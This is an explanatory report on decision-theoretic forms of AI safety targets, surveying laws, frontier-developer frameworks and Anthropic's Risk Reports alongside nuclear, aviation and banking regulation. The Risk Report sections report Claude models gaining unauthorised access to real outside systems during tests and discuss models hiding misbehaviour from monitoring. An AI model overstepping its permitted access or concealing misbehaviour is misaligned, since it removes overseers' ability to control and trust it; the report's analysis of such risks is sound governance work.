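# Regret bounds, worst-case limits and expected-harm estimates as AI safety targets

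## What are the three ways to state a safety target?

A safety target is a stated limit that a system must meet before its maker may release it or keep it in use. Regulators have long set such limits for aircraft, nuclear reactors and banks. When a developer finishes a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, somebody must decide whether the risk is low enough to let people use it, before anyone knows for certain what the model can do or what its users will do with it. A target can limit the harm expected on average, the harm in the worst case that nobody has ruled out, or the regret, which is the loss beyond what the best available choice would have caused.

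All three forms come from decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome depends on facts the chooser does not know. People who agree on every number can still reach three different decisions about the same model, depending on which form they use.

### Options, states and losses

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) builds such problems from a set of options, a list of states of the world, and a function that gives the value of each option in each state. A developer's options might be full release, restricted release (for example, only to vetted customers or with some abilities switched off), and holding the model back. A state of the world is one complete way the unknown facts could be. A realistic list would be long, since a model can be dangerous in many ways, but two states, "safe" and "dangerous", are enough to show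 how the criteria work.

Manski scores outcomes by welfare, which the chooser wants to be high. The statistician Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, instead used loss, a number for how bad a given decision is when a given state is the true one. The two differ only in sign, and the choice of what to count in the loss matters much more. Loss can include harm alone, or harm plus forgone benefit, meaning the good that people would have got from the model but did not. The example below counts both, which is why holding the model back adds to the loss.

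Write L(a, s) for the loss of option a in state s, and p(s) for the probability of that state. Expected loss is the average over states, weighted by their probabilities:

E(a) = Σₛ p(s) · L(a, s)

Worst-case loss is the largest loss over all the states on the list:

W(a) = maxₛ L(a, s)

Regret needs one more quantity. Let B(s) be the smallest loss that any available option has in state s, that is, what a chooser who knew the state would pay. The regret of an option in that state is the difference, and its maximum regret is the largest such difference over the states:

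R(a, s) = L(a, s) − B(s)

M(a) = maxₛ R(a, s)

Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose maximum regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse the outcome is than the best one that was achievable in the same circumstances. People sometimes confuse this rule with minimising the worst-case loss, but Manski notes that the two agree only in special cases.

### A release decision with three answers

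The figures in this table are illustrative. The expected losses assume a 10% chance that the model is dangerous.

| Option | Loss if safe | Loss if dangerous | Expected loss | Worst-case loss | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 100 | **10** | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Restricted release | 20 | 60 | 24 | 60 | 20 | 10 | **20** |
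| Holding back | 50 | 50 | 50 | **50** | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Each figure in the regret columns is an option's loss minus the loss of the best option in the same case. If the model is safe, full release is best, with a loss of 0, so each option's regret equals its loss. If the model is dangerous, holding back is best, with a loss of 50, so each option's regret is its loss minus 50.

Full release has the lowest expected loss, holding back has the lowest worst-case loss, and restricted release has the lowest maximum regret. Restricted release has the lowest maximum regret because its loss is never far from that of the best option, even though it is not the best option in either state. Holding back has the lowest worst-case loss because it loses 10 points less than restricted release in the dangerous state. The worst-case comparison ignores the safe state, where holding back loses 30 points more than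 restricted release.

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) write that decision theorists agree on one step, which is to drop any option if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. This rule eliminates none of the options in the table. Dominitz and Manski hold that there is no single optimal method for choosing among them, only reasonable ones, and they count all three criteria as reasonable.

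The option with the lowest expected loss depends on p, the probability of danger. The expected losses are 100p for full release, 20 + 40p for restricted release and 50 for holding back. Full release is therefore best when p is below 1/3, restricted release when p is between 1/3 and 3/4, and holding back when p is above 3/4. Two reviewers who put p at 2% and 30% would both choose full release, but a third who put it at 40% would choose restricted release.

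Worst-case loss and maximum regret ignore p, so they give the same answer whether the chance of danger is one in a million or 99%. That is attractive to anyone who thinks the available probability estimates are worthless, but hard to defend where the estimates are good. It also makes the answer depend heavily on the list of states, because the only way to disregard a remote danger is to remove it from the list. Dominitz and Manski therefore treat drawing up a realistic list as the part of the problem that takes intelligence. Listing too few states wrongly rules out some options, and listing too many wrongly retains some. None of the three criteria can cover a danger that nobody thought to list.

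### Where the criteria come from

Minimising expected loss is the oldest of the three, and Manski dates its origins to the 1700s. In its modern form, Bayesian decision theory, the chooser assigns every state a probability based on their own beliefs, then chooses the option with the lowest average loss under those probabilities.

The worst-case rule comes from Wald. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces it from a 1939 paper to Wald's 1950 book. Wald wanted to treat statistical problems as decisions that can lead to losses, and wanted a solution that did not depend on having probabilities for the states. Wald proposed choosing the procedure whose greatest expected loss is smallest, as if playing a game in which Nature picks the state and wants the player to do badly. Wald did not take this motive literally, and argued only that, because Nature's choice is unknown, acting on that assumption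 is "perhaps not unreasonable". Others adopted the game framing, and *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) soon compared several criteria for such games by the axioms they satisfy.

Regret entered decision theory in 1951, when the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published Leonard Savage's review of Wald's 1950 book. According to Giocoli, Savage measured each act by its shortfall from the best act in the same state, and called the version based on plain losses ultra-pessimistic. Savage credited the general idea to Wald, who had mostly considered problems in which the best act in every state has zero loss, so the shortfall equals the plain loss.

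Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, illustrated the objection with a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one means a loss of 1 unit whatever its condition. Using it means a loss of 10 if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound. Someone who minimises the worst plain loss throws the ladder away however many tests suggest that it is sound, because no test can bring the worst-case loss below 1.

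The release table has the same structure. If the model is dangerous, every option gives a loss of at least 50, and holding the model back gives exactly 50 without any testing. Suppose a developer fully releases a model if it passes an evaluation and holds it back if it fails, and the evaluation wrongly fails 10% of safe models and wrongly passes 20% of dangerous ones. Averaged over the evaluation's possible results, the loss for a dangerous model is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60, which is worse than the 50 from holding every model back untested. Under this policy, the average loss for a dangerous model exceeds 50 whenever the evaluation sometimes passes dangerous models, however small its error rate.

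Maximum regret does respond to evidence. Manski shows that when there are two options, the regret of a test-based policy in a given state is the probability of choosing the wrong option multiplied by how much worse that option is. For the policy just described, that is 0.1 × 50 = 5 if the model is safe and 0.2 × 50 = 10 if it is dangerous. The maximum is 10, half the maximum regret of restricted release without a test. This gives a field that spends heavily on evaluating models before release a reason to prefer regret to plain worst-case loss, at least where the loss includes forgone benefit.

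Savage called the rule at best a rule of thumb and later, in the preface to the 1972 edition, listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics. Savage also disliked the word "regret" because it sounded emotional and suggested that the chooser would eventually find out the size of the mistake. Later writers adopted the word anyway, but the second objection applies to AI because a developer that holds a model back may never learn whether it was safe.

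### Expected regret and expected loss rank options identically

It is tempting to think that averaging regret over the states would give a compromise between expected loss and minimax regret. As a way of choosing it gives nothing new. Take the average of R(a, s) and put in its definition:

Σₛ p(s) · R(a, s) = Σₛ p(s) · L(a, s) − Σₛ p(s) · B(s)

The left side is expected regret, and the first term on the right is expected loss. The last term is the average loss of a chooser who always knows the state. It does not depend on *a*, so it is the same for every option, and subtracting it does not change their order. A developer who commits to minimising expected regret under one set of probabilities is therefore committing to minimise expected loss. In the table, the last term is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 50 = 5, so the expected losses of 10, 24 and 50 become expected regrets of 5, 19 and 45. *Minimax decision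 rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) uses the same equivalence for planning costs.

The equivalence no longer holds once a maximum replaces the average, because the amount subtracted then differs between options. Full release has its largest regret in the dangerous state, where 50 is subtracted from its loss, while restricted release and holding back have theirs in the safe state, where nothing is subtracted. Full release therefore has the same maximum regret as holding back, even though its worst-case loss is twice as large.

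The maximum can be taken over probability distributions as well as over states. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012) defines an option's maximum expected regret as its largest expected regret across a set of distributions. This suits a chooser who trusts a range of probabilities but no single one. Savage had a related idea for groups that must act together, such as a jury or a panel of experts. Each member has their own probabilities and measures an option's shortfall against the option that member thinks best. The group then chooses the option whose largest shortfall for any member is smallest.

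*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) presents a rule, due to Yager, for cases between having one firm distribution and having none. The chooser places some weight on single states and leaves the rest on a group of states without dividing it. The rule takes the largest regret within each group and averages these regrets by weight. It reduces to expected regret if all the weight is on single states, and becomes minimax regret if all of it is undivided. In the release example, suppose the chooser leaves a share w undivided and splits the remainder nine to one in favour of safety. The weighted average is then 5 + 45w for full release and 19 + w for restricted release, so the choice switches from full to restricted release once w passes about 0.32. With these numbers, regret can change a developer's decision even if the developer leaves only about a third of the weight undivided.

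Minimising maximum regret is not always equivalent to minimising expected loss under some set of probabilities. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* gives an example with three options and three scenarios in which no assignment of probabilities would lead to the option that minimises maximum regret. Some people describe minimax rules as roughly equivalent to giving every scenario equal weight, and the two approaches do agree in the table, where restricted release has both the lowest maximum regret and the lowest expected loss at even odds.

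Regret also adds nothing if the loss counts only the harm that the model causes. Holding back then has a loss of 0 in every state, the lowest possible, so B(s) is always 0 and each option's regret equals its loss. Maximum regret therefore equals worst-case loss. Savage set the general result as an exercise, in which the two quantities are equal exactly when the best available act in each state earns zero. A regret target therefore differs from a limit on harm only if the loss also includes forgone benefit, or if holding back can lead to harm.

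### Choosing an option and passing a limit

Minimising a quantity is a choice rule that ranks the options and always produces a best option, or a tie. A safety target is a limit, a fixed number that each option either stays within or exceeds, so several options may pass, or none. Decision theory is mostly about choice rules rather than limits, and results about one do not automatically apply to the other.

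If the chance of danger is 10%, a limit of 30 on expected loss allows both full and restricted release, and the developer can choose between them. A limit of 60 on worst-case loss allows restricted release and holding back. If the developer then picks the one with the lower expected loss, it will choose restricted release without having to consider regret. Regulation often works this way, with the authority setting the limit and the company choosing its preferred option among those that meet it.

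If the limit on worst-case loss were 40, the developer would breach it whatever it did, since even holding back means a loss of 50. A limit on harm alone avoids this problem as long as holding back is harmless, because holding back would always meet it.

Limits on maximum regret also have a floor, below which nothing the developer does can satisfy them. Savage called the smallest maximum regret that any act can achieve the minimax value, written L\*. In the table it is 20 if the developer must pick one of the three options outright. Savage also allowed randomised choices, and choosing full release with probability 1/6 and restricted release with probability 5/6 would lower it to about 16.7. To find the floor, a regulator needs loss figures for every option in every state, including options that the developer never proposed. To apply a limit on expected or worst-case loss, the regulator needs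 figures only for the release under review.

The equivalence between expected regret and expected loss also fails for limits. At even odds of danger, the three options have expected losses of 50, 40 and 50. A chooser who knows the state has an average loss of 25, so the expected regrets are 25, 15 and 25. Under a limit of 25, every option fails on expected loss and passes on expected regret. In this example, a limit of K on expected regret is equivalent to a limit of K + 50p on expected loss, so it loosens as p, the probability of danger, rises, though a regulator might expect it to tighten. The loosening is defensible because some of the loss in the dangerous state is unavoidable, and it seems unfair to count that loss against any one option.

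Machine learning researchers also use the word "regret" for a running total. A learning system makes many decisions in a row, and its cumulative regret after T rounds is the sum of its losses minus the losses that a reference policy would have had over the same rounds:

Cumulative regret = Σₜ (system's loss in round t − reference policy's loss in round t), for t from 1 to T

The reference policy is often the best single policy for the whole run, which is an easier standard than the best choice in every round. The sum also doesn't show how the losses are distributed across rounds. A total of 100 over 10,000 rounds can come from 10,000 losses of 0.01 or from a single loss of 100. A release decision resembles a single round, so a bound on the total does little to limit the loss from that decision unless the bound is smaller than the loss the regulator fears.

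## What do the targets for frontier models say now?

Lawmakers and AI companies have defined which harms count as catastrophic and which model abilities call for safeguards, but they have mostly avoided stating what probability of catastrophe they would allow. Where they do weigh risks, their rules come closest to a limit on expected harm, with words such as "low" or "acceptable" instead of a number. None of these rules limits regret, though Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does take forgone benefits into account in its decisions.

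### Laws define the catastrophe but leave its probability open

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

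A risk threshold needs both a severity and a likelihood, and SB 53 specifies only the severity. The word "foreseeable" excludes far-fetched scenarios, but one lawyer could read it as covering a chance of one in a million, and another as requiring at least one in a thousand. SB 53 also does not forbid releasing a model that carries a catastrophic risk. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. Developers therefore set their own limits, and the state can penalise them for not following their frameworks.

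New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The bill that the legislature originally passed would have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A court would probably have decided whether a risk was unreasonable by weighing the danger against the model's benefits and the cost of precautions, which is close to an expected-loss test. Later amendments dropped the ban and adopted a definition of catastrophic risk like California's.

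The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets a firmer rule. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Commitment 4 of its safety and security chapter, a company may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks (large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause) are acceptable. To determine this, the company defines measurable tiers for each risk. It must define them by what the model can do, may add estimates of risk, and must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must then explain why staying within the tiers keeps each risk, and the total risk, acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case its evaluations are wrong or its safeguards work less well than expected.

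The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so the Code's target is closest to a limit on expected harm. The safety margin adds some worst-case protection, since the company has to allow for having underestimated the danger. But each company writes its own acceptance criteria, so two companies could set quite different tiers for the same danger and both comply, although the Commission's AI Office can challenge a weak justification.

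A prohibition can apply without any estimate of probability. The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. An official would only have to establish that a system has a banned trait, and the developer could not avoid the ban by showing that the chance of harm was tiny. In the earlier release example, a ban would leave holding back as the only option. The worst-case rule leads to the same choice, but only after comparing losses. The bill's sponsors have in effect made that comparison in advance for a whole class of systems, so the ban's merit depends on how well they define the class.

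### What the companies have promised

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" model could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI will release a High model only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is similar. Once a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model.

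Both companies mix two of the three forms of target. Their capability tests measure what a model could do if nobody restrained it, which is worst-case reasoning. Their release decisions depend on how far the safeguards reduce the danger, which is a judgement about likelihood. Neither company gives a figure for "sufficiently" or "acceptable".

Anthropic used to work in much the same way. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause. Anthropic changed this when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company no longer promises to bring its own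 risks down to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals do, because the total risk depends on every developer.

The capability thresholds remain, but the strictest standards attached to them are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. For example, if a model could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This standard limits the increase in probability but does not quantify "significantly".

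The policy's main decision procedure is in the Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. For each threat, the company analyses the absolute risk, meaning the risk left after its safeguards. It then gives an overall assessment and explains whether it believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the analysis is good enough and what to do about the models. If the case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it.

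A risk-benefit determination is a choice rule, closest to picking the option with the lowest expected loss when forgone benefit counts as a loss. In the earlier example, it would favour full release despite the heavy loss if the model turned out to be dangerous. Under this kind of rule, a large enough benefit can justify almost any risk, which a fixed limit on harm would not allow.

Anthropic has also made some commitments that depend on what its competitors do. One applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

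### Expected harm, in words

Anthropic said its Risk Reports would "quantify risk", but the first, the February *Risk Report* (2026), gives its overall ratings in words. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risks from sabotage by its models and from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". It concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because continuing to operate kept it in a position to do potentially beneficial things.

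In a footnote, Anthropic gives some expected-value arithmetic behind these words. It reasons that if its models raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half, the expected harm would be about half the expected harm from the catastrophe itself. But the footnote gives no probability for either harm.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defines misalignment more formally, as a property of a model's internal processing. Processing is misaligned if it could affect the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic set for the model. The risk is the total catastrophic harm expected from such processing despite safeguards. The assessment focuses on two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one that Anthropic calls Model 2.

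Anthropic first splits this total into three parts:

Total risk = covered risk + risk by unlisted routes + risk from engineered misalignment

Covered risk comes from misalignment that arose unintentionally and could cause harm by one of eight routes that the company lists, such as interference with safety research. Engineered misalignment is the kind that somebody put there on purpose. Anthropic then divides covered risk among misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear across a broad range of situations (pervasive), and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones (context-dependent). For each kind, the risk is a product:

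Risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm not prevented

Anthropic's ratings for these terms are roughly as follows.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low (one rating for probability and harm) | Low (same rating) | Low |

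The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the decomposition an accounting identity, which is true by definition and would be useful if anyone could measure its terms. To use the formula, Anthropic has to state which claims its conclusion depends on, and outsiders can then challenge them one at a time. But the formula can't produce a total from verbal ratings. Two "low" probabilities multiply to one in a hundred if "low" means one in ten, and to one in a million if it means one in a thousand. The missing rating is a bigger problem, because the harm from a severely misaligned model might be enormous, and a "very low" probability is reassuring only if it is small in proportion to the harm.

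Adding harms together also causes a problem, because the total cannot be smaller than any of its parts. Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low. As thezvi points out, its rating for total risk therefore could not have been better than low, whatever it concluded about the other risks.

Thezvi also objects to the last column. The share of harm that safeguards prevent has to be estimated for a world with misalignment that nobody has noticed. In that world, Anthropic's monitoring has already failed once, and its other safeguards are probably worse than it thinks. Anthropic partly allows for this by saying only that harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. But several of its other claims depend on the same premise, that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding misbehaviour. This premise lets the company treat the absence of observed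 misbehaviour as evidence that there is none. If it is wrong, several terms in the formula rise together.

### Why "very low" became "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the equivalent risk as very low but not negligible. In an April update on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, it kept the rating at very low but judged the risk to be higher than for earlier models. In August, it raised the rating to low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

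Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on July 30, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and a fourth case, from January, emerged in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

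None of these cases was a catastrophe, and they matter to the rating mainly as evidence about whether dangerous behaviour would be detected. Anthropic's argument holds only if somebody would probably notice such behaviour in time. The company found these incidents only through a large retrospective search, which thezvi takes as a reason to doubt that it would notice.

Anthropic still thought that its detailed claims indicated a very low covered risk, but it chose the higher rating out of caution because it had become less certain. That choice could be consistent with an expected-harm target, since greater uncertainty can raise an average. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01%, and gives 10% weight to the possibility that it is 1%. The average is then about 0.11%, eleven times the figure the reviewer thinks most likely. Because the report expresses the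 change in adjectives rather than numbers, a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic made an adjustment of this sort or simply added a margin.

A rating can also be wrong because a safeguard was not running. In February, Anthropic listed real-time filters among the protections that kept weapons risk very low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* later reported that the filters had not covered contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The February rating was therefore based on more protection than there was, though the true risk may have changed little because contractors are presumably a smaller and better-known group than the public.

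### What the outside reviewers found

In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research and development. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field.

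The main evidence in the section was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees about how they used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. It added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A more basic criticism was that the argument considered only full automation. It omitted a state of the world, in the decision-theory sense, in which AI falls well short of full automation but still speeds up research substantially and dangerously.

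By August, Anthropic was reporting less confidence than before because its most concrete task-based tests no longer detected improvements in its models. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November, after getting much more access to company data. The reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

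Outside review is still partly at Anthropic's discretion. Version 3.4 of the policy requires a full external review when Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

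### Why companies test capabilities instead of limiting risk

A target could limit risk directly. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) gave the example of a rule that the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They thought such thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because these specify how much risk is too much, but much harder to evaluate reliably.

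A developer can test whether a model can perform a task by giving it the task. To estimate the risk, the developer also needs to know how many people would attempt an attack, how much the model would help them, whether its safeguards would hold, and how well the victims could defend themselves. Someone must also decide how many expected deaths are acceptable. A company has little authority and no commercial reason to publish such a number, and Koessler and colleagues thought regulators should ultimately set it.

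They advised using both kinds of threshold. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would bring a model to that level, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for its decisions. Developers have largely adopted capability thresholds without publishing the risk level they are based on, so outsiders can check whether a model has crossed a threshold but not whether the threshold is set correctly.

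Capability thresholds have also become harder to test than they were in 2024. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached the automated-research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Such a delay is roughly what a worst-case rule would recommend.

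Part of Anthropic's automated-research threshold no longer describes a capability. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a given period, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the speed, the gain over the same period would be 81-fold. Laboratory tests of a model can't detect a doubling in the speed of the whole field, so Anthropic has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI's help. The same sort of causal question made risk thresholds unattractive.

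METR's November finding shows that a threshold can be a poor proxy for risk, since a model may plausibly have crossed it while the risk stayed low. A company whose model does this will want to move the threshold, and sometimes it will be right to. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, saying that the new version tracked the danger better, and the August report also covers an updated threshold for automated research. thezvi expects developers to keep adjusting any threshold that a model crosses without apparent harm. Because Anthropic has not published an acceptable level of risk, outsiders have no good way to tell whether a revision corrects a threshold or loosens it. If it had, it could defend each revision by showing that the new threshold still kept risk below that level.

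## How do nuclear, aviation and financial regulators state acceptable risk?

Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and banking have published the kind of figures that AI companies leave out, but they seldom rely on those figures alone. They combine a limit on probability or average loss with a rule that covers specified bad events, however unlikely. They also commonly use tests that resemble regret, in which they compare a new product with an existing one or weigh the benefit of a further precaution against its cost.

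| Regime | Limit or test | Closest form | How a company shows that it complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear: safety goals | Core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years | Expected harm | Probability model of the plant |
| US nuclear: design-basis accidents | At most 25 rem of radiation over two hours at the site boundary | Worst case | Cautious calculation for each listed accident |
| Aviation: probability | Each catastrophic failure condition at most about once in a billion flight hours | Expected harm | Failure rates of parts, combined by calculation |
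| Aviation: single failures | No single failure may cause a catastrophe | Worst case | Review of each possible failure |
| UK safety law: upper limit | Risk of death for a member of the public at most 1 in 10,000 a year | Expected harm | Safety case |
| UK safety law: further precautions | Take them unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | Regret | Comparison of costs and benefits |
| Banking: trading losses | Capital to cover the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes | Between expected and worst case | Comparison of forecasts with actual losses |
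| Banking: stress tests | Enough capital left after a severe recession | Worst case | Simulation of a set scenario |
| European railways | At least as safe overall as an equivalent existing system | Regret | Comparison with that system |
| Medicines | Not worse than a standard drug by more than a set margin | Regret | Clinical trial |

The frequency limits belong with expected-harm estimates because they fix an event's severity and cap how often it may happen on average.

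### Nuclear power

US law requires reactors to provide "adequate protection" but does not define it. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, explains that early regulators could not calculate the probability of an accident. Instead, they required each plant to be able to handle a chosen set of severe hypothetical accidents, analyzed under cautious assumptions. No method for quantifying reactor risk existed until 1975.

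These hypothetical events are now known as design-basis accidents. In an example from course notes by MIT's Department of Nuclear Science and Engineering, the emergency cooling system must handle a complete break of the largest coolant pipe while the plant has lost outside power and one active part of the cooling system has failed in the worst possible place. This requirement applies however unlikely the combination is. *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives the dose limit for such accidents as 25 rem over two hours, about 40 times what an average American receives in a year.

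This is a worst-case rule over a list that regulators wrote, which leaves out some possible events. For example, US designers need not protect a reactor against an attack by an enemy of the United States. The list can also be wrong. The operator of the Fukushima plant had assessed it against a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that hit in 2011 was about 14 metres high.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on numerical goals after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its 1986 policy sets two goals. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Industry guidance for new designs translates these goals into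 yearly probabilities of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer.

These risks depend partly on where a plant is, so the NRC also uses simpler figures for the reactor itself. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000. The 1986 policy also proposed a limit of once in a million reactor-years for any "large release". NRC staff spent years trying to define "large" but gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make this limit far stricter than the health goals it was meant to serve. California's SB 53, by contrast, defines the harm but doesn't specify an acceptable likelihood.

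The NRC's advisory committee, which drafted the first trial goals in 1980, wanted separate limits on core melts and on releases after a melt. It doubted that anyone could show, with very high confidence, a melt frequency far below one in 10,000 reactor-years, because of earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures. Suppose a regulator wants at most one large release in 100,000 reactor-years. Under a single limit, a designer could claim that the core would melt only that rarely and build a weak containment. Separate limits of one melt in 10,000 reactor-years and one containment failure in ten melts give the same overall limit, but the designer has to support two claims, each more modest than the original. If one claim is wrong, the other protection is still in place.

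The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses its numerical safety goals mainly to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough. In 1990, it decided that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, so a plant gets its licence by complying with the regulations. The figures still affect decisions after licensing. If a plant exceeds the figure for core-damage or early-release frequency, the NRC expects its owner to propose only changes that lower that frequency or leave it the same.

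The goals also limit the risk to each neighbour, not the number of people one accident might kill. A plant near a city and a plant near a village can meet the same individual limit, even though an accident near the city would kill far more people. The 1980 draft gave extra weight to accidents with many early deaths, but the 1986 policy did not adopt this weighting. An AI target that limited only each person's risk would have the same weakness, and it would matter more because the main concern with AI is harm to very many people at once.

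### A new reactor rule without a number

The NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), known as Part 53, took effect in April as an optional alternative to the older licensing rules. It keeps both kinds of target. The eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements*, part of the US government's online code of regulations, requires a plant to meet one set of criteria for design-basis accidents and another for all other events its designers must consider.

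Some commenters on the draft objected to the design-basis limit because a dose without a frequency cannot express a risk. The NRC replied that this part of the rule is deliberately independent of frequency, and that a risk assessment of other events complements it. Others thought 25 rem was too high, since international bodies recommend 2 to 10 rem for the public in an emergency. The NRC answered that the figure is meant for choosing design features, and that it does not consider 25 rem an acceptable dose.

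For the other events, Part 53 contains no number. Applicants must propose measures of total risk, and limits on them, that the NRC finds acceptable (quoted in Reckley 2026, *A Perspective on Systematic Risk Evaluations*). They may use the 1986 health goals or something else. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticises the rule for not clearly defining "safe enough". The NRC says that no single requirement decides what is safe enough, and in August 2026 it issued a draft guide on acceptable approaches. Companies also write their own criteria under the EU's code for AI models, but a reactor owner needs the NRC's approval before starting the plant.

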